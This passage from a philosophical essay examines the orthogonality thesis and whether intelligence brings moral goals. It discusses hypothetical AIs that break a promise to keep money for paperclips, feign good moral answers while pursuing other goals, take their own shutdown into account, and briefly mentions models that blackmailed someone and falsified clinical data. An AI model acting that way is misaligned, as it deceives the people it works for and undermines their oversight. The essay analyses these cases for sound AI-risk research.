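3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle fills the gaps with premises that he considers non-moral. To reach line 2, he adds that in English, saying these words in the right conditions is promising, and that those conditions held. For instance, Jones was speaking seriously and was not hypnotised or acting in a play. Line 3 follows because to promise is, by definition, to place oneself under an obligation. Searle thinks the last two steps also hold by definition, as long as nobody can give a reason why the obligation is void or why Jones should break his word. The conclusion is that Jones ought to pay, whether or not paying helps him get what he wants.

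An obvious objection is that the argument relies on a moral premise, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle answers that this premise is true by definition, like the statement that triangles have three sides. He thinks people who doubt it are really asking whether we ought to have the practice of promising at all.

This answer makes the conclusion look weaker. A chess player whose king is in check ought to get out of check, and this follows from the position and the rules. A spectator who thinks chess is a waste of time can agree, because the "ought" only reports what the rules require. Perhaps Jones likewise ought to pay only in the sense that the rules of promising require it. If "ought" means more than that, Russell's test counts "Anyone who promises to pay ought to pay" as normative, because the sentence becomes false if we choose as ideal a world in which somebody breaks such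 a promise. Searle's derivation could therefore refute Hume's law only in the wide sense, which also covers inferences that depend on the meanings of words.

In *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, Tsohatzidis (2020) finds a further problem in Searle's later work. Searle came to think that some sounds count as a promise only because a community gives them that status, and that giving a status always creates rights or obligations. He also classes every statement about rights and obligations as evaluative. On this later view, "Jones has promised" is already evaluative, so the derivation no longer starts from plain facts. Tsohatzidis also denies that promises always create obligations.

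Suppose that all these objections fail, and that the workshop planner takes Jones's place and promises Smith five dollars for some wire. It deduces that it ought to pay. It also predicts that Smith will never ask for the money, and five dollars would buy enough wire for another 400 paperclips. Since it ranks plans by paperclips, it keeps the money. It has accepted every line of the derivation and made no mistake in logic. Like some people who owe money, it would pay only if that served its own goal, for example if Smith were otherwise likely to stop selling it wire.

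Searle's later work gives opponents of the thesis a stronger argument. According to Tsohatzidis, Searle came to think that a promise gives the promiser a reason to act that does not depend on his desires, and that he necessarily recognises this reason because he created it. But a swindler can recognise that he has a reason to repay his friend without being moved by it. To conclude that the planner would pay, we would have to add that recognising such a reason moves every agent strongly enough to act. The conclusion would depend on that premise about motivation whether or not Searle had refuted Hume's law.

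### Would a superintelligence find the moral truth and follow it?

Most opponents of the thesis do not try to deduce oughts from facts. They think that a superintelligence would find out what is right in the way it finds out everything else. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the argument into six steps:

1. There are true facts about morality.
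2. Greater intelligence tends to bring more true beliefs.
3. So it tends to bring more true moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a good reason and a motive not to do it.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which are probably true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

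The post's title is stronger than its conclusion, which is only about what is likely. The post concedes in a footnote that its argument does not work against the weak form of Yudkowsky's thesis, that some possible agent pursues paperclips. It is aimed at Armstrong's stronger claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. People who read a lot have more true beliefs than people who don't, but they are not better informed on every subject. Some defenders of the argument reply that a machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that nobody can be a married bachelor, so if it can discover such truths by reasoning, it could discover moral truths too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks reasoning could never reach moral truths. But the workshop planner needs correct arithmetic to count its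 springs, and it would count them equally well with false moral beliefs. Making its moral beliefs consistent might not correct them either. Smith's imaginary philosophers Shinger and Shcanlon each had coherent moral views but disagreed, so if there is a moral truth, at least one of them had missed it.

Defenders also appeal to Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. They argue that a much more intelligent man would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. But in Parfit's story the man already knows this. He knows that the operation he chooses to have on a Tuesday will hurt more than the alternative, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesdays are just a convention of the calendar. Parfit's complaint is about what the man wants, so more knowledge would not help. Assuming that great intelligence would cure him means assuming that intelligence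 improves final goals, which is the point in dispute.

The argument depends most on step 4. The post acknowledges that a strong externalist will reject this step, and offers two defences. The first is that an ideally rational agent has a decisive reason not to pursue what it judges wrong, but an intelligent machine need not be ideally rational. The second is that a sufficiently rational agent has at least some motivation not to pursue what it judges wrong. Other desires can outweigh that motivation, so the second defence supports step 5 only if the moral motive is usually the strongest.

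Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the full set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The assumptions are that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that learning it compels the agent to act on it. Häggström doubts that all three hold, but admits that if they did, a superintelligent paperclip-maker would probably abandon its goal.

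Some philosophers hold both of the necessary views, moral realism and internalism. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung expects the true share to be lower, because realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Many of the internalists also accept only a qualified form of the view, and the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

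Dung then grants the strongest form of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates whoever makes it. Even this does not rule out a superintelligence that says "Killing is wrong" and turns everyone into paperclips, because internalists can deny that it is making moral judgements, as they do with Carl. Dung calls this "not comforting".

Some people who find moral realism attractive do not expect it to guarantee good machines. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths with theorems, which humans, aliens and AIs would all prove alike. She concludes that there would be only "a decent chance" that humans and AIs would share values, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are open questions. She adds that we can break moral laws but not physical ones, so recognising an obligation does not force anyone to meet it. An AI that found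 that the true morality differed from the values we gave it would also be obliged to disobey us.

The true morality might not be good for us either. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure matters. A machine acting on this would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts almost all of the accessible universe but leaves us the Milky Way.

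Hume's law makes little difference to the six steps. Even if it is true, a machine could reach moral truths without deducing them, as Sinhababu and the intuitionists think people do. If it is false, step 3 is easier to defend, at least for a machine that learned the right definitions, but step 4 is just as doubtful.

### Predicting people

According to another argument, a machine could not avoid moral knowledge. The premises are that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, and that people's behaviour depends on those truths so closely that nobody could predict it well without understanding them. A machine that wanted to turn the world into paperclips would have to predict how people would try to stop it, so it would come to understand morality and be moved to spare us.

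If this worked, it would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph, namely the agents that combine great intelligence with plans that harm people. It would not rule out a machine that counted sand on a distant planet and never dealt with anybody, a machine whose plan was so subtle that nobody noticed it until it was too late, or a machine so powerful that it did not matter what people did.

The premise about prediction is the weak one. People act on what they believe is right, and they may be mistaken. To predict how a planter in 1800 would respond to a slave revolt, a machine would need to know what planters thought about slavery, which it could not work out from the fact that slavery is wrong. Even if moral truth explains some of what people do, such as why many came to oppose slavery, the machine could learn people's moral opinions without sharing them, as an atheist can predict which days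 a religious neighbour will fast.

Hume's law does not matter here, because the machine learns about morality from observing people and does not have to deduce it.

*A testable approach to AI value alignment* also uses the example of slavery, which a superintelligence successfully given the values of the 1800s would have allowed. The essay argues that the orthogonality thesis does not rule out an AI's values converging with others' through inquiry, if the AI's goal is to promote some property that we can learn more about. This is true, and a defender of the thesis can accept it. A machine whose goal is to do what is right would change its behaviour as it learned more about what is right, just as a machine whose goal is to cure malaria would change its methods, but someone would first have to give it the goal of doing what is right.

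The most common mistake is to treat a grasp of ethics as evidence of good goals. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of decisions by robots and AIs in science fiction, reports that a language model understood the ethics and the human intentions involved in the paperclip scenario, and suggests that this challenges the orthogonality thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a chatbot rejects a plan to infect all living people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and gives good moral reasons. These results are evidence against stories in which a superintelligence causes a disaster because it misunderstands what we meant. They are much weaker evidence against a machine that understands us but has other goals, since such a machine, like Miles's stamp collector, would give the same answers if they helped it achieve those goals.

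### Whether general intelligence includes judging one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis if "intelligence" means what Bostrom means by it. They object to its use in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
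3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They say that the first premise is about general intelligence, like ours but much greater, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goals one has. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon think using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not help. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize there are better things to do, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of this as we are.

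If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, but it is not a threat because it considers nothing outside the game. To be dangerous, a successor would have to think about things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think this could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Drawing a line between such thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

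Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that we can, but would not accept all of them. For example, becoming more intelligent makes a machine less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "better" means "leads to more wins", so it would reject the claim that, other things being equal, keeping promises is better.

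This last step is unconvincing. A machine could know what we mean by "better" without sharing our goals, as a vegetarian knows what a butcher means by "a good cut". Häggström has another reply that does not depend on that step. We could define the moral claim without reference to the machine's goals, for instance in terms of the Ten Commandments or total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could then agree that killing everybody would be wrong in that sense and respond, "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games".

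So both sides can agree that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but the question is whether it would change them. Häggström expects that it rarely would, because it would judge any new goal by its old one, which is also why Clippy would refuse to rewrite itself.

In exceptional cases, an AI can best serve its current goal by replacing it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip-maker. It threatens to destroy the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts its goal. In return, it offers to preserve a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip-maker rewrites itself to care about ecosystems because it works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, not because it has seen that ecosystems matter more.

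The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that its goal was narrow and adopt a worthier one. Häggström answered, much like Miles, that if it did, its final goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have paperclips as a stable final goal.

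Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. This seems wrong, since monks and hunger strikers act against such drives for something they care about more. Dung's better reply is that machines may differ from people, and their goals may come from a process separate from their reasoning. Müller and Cannon's objection works only if no designs are like this, because the orthogonality thesis requires only that some are.

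Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight but no moral motivation. They say it is unclear whether an AI without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But this machine lacks only moral motivation, and is still strongly motivated to win at Go.

Their objection therefore depends on the premise that an agent able to reflect on its goals will replace bad ones with better ones. Whether Hume's law is true does not settle this. Reflection may change an agent's goals without deducing anything from facts, so it could still do so if the law is true. If the law is false, the machine might prove that its goal is bad, but it would still have to decide what to do about that.

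Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there are positions between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. An AI's goal, drifting as the AI revises it, can be compared to rainwater running downhill until it settles in a lake. The orthogonality thesis implies that the water could settle almost anywhere on the map, while the Tall Order implies that it all runs into a single lake. There might instead be a few dozen lakes. Engineers could not then choose any goal they liked, but they could try to start the AI where its goal would drift toward a good one.

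### Whether intelligence needs particular values

Dung thinks that anyone who wants to undermine the thesis must show that an agent cannot have, or learn, certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes closer to showing this than the arguments about moral truth do. It starts from what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that nobody can examine every possibility that might matter. A chess game with about thirty possible moves at each of sixty turns can go 30<sup>60</sup> (roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>) ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. An intelligent agent must ignore nearly all of them, and it needs something that determines which ones to ignore.

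The paper argues that values determine what is relevant for living things. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without having to work out what would happen if it swallowed. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and the paper says they absorb human values along with it. It concludes that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would not propose using human flesh, and that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to such models.

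The paper calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic", which leaves open that such a machine could exist. But it also argues that any realistic utility function is "physically uncomputable", which would make a machine that strictly maximised one impossible.

This second claim is true of a machine that examines every possibility, such as AIXI, but defenders of the thesis do not need such a machine. Chess engines do not examine every sequence of moves. They use rough methods, learned or built in, to tell which positions are promising, and they use them only to win. Clippy's goal could guide its learning in the same way. The agent needs a sense of what is relevant to its goal, and the paper uses the word "values" both for this and for concern about other people. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* separates the two more carefully, arguing that any agent with a goal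 comes to make value judgements about the steps towards it, but that the final goal "can itself remain axiomatic".

The claim about likelihood is more plausible for systems trained on human text, since people mostly write that murder is wrong. But human writing also includes crime novels and poisoning manuals, and the models that blackmailed Kyle and falsified clinical data were trained on such text too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also concedes that AI agents selected for copying themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, and that their intelligence would make them more dangerous than a computer virus. Such agents would be intelligent and hostile, so the paper does not show that intelligence requires concern for people.

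The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, points to evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths and proposes that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other features of a situation depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung answers that understanding morality does not entail caring about it. This reply may be inadequate, because the sensitivity Railton has in mind could include being motivated by what matters morally. But Railton does not claim that a superintelligence could only be built with this sensitivity, so his view concerns what is likely, and evidence about human brains is a weak guide to how machines learn.

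Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, denies that the paperclip-maker is possible and calls it "a logical contradiction". The argument covers any physical intelligence operating in the real world and draws on principles from cybernetics, the study of control systems. One is Ashby's law of requisite variety, roughly that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it meets. A paperclip-maker living among people might therefore need a detailed model of their moral reactions. That would give it knowledge of ethics, but Morari would still have to show that the knowledge must guide its choices. Calling the machine a contradiction also overstates the case, since an argument that relies on how physical systems work can show at most that nobody could build one.

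None of these arguments about intelligence and values uses Hume's law or its denial. They concern how a mind learns what to attend to. A frog, for example, would attend to flies whether or not facts about frogs entailed anything about what ought to be done.
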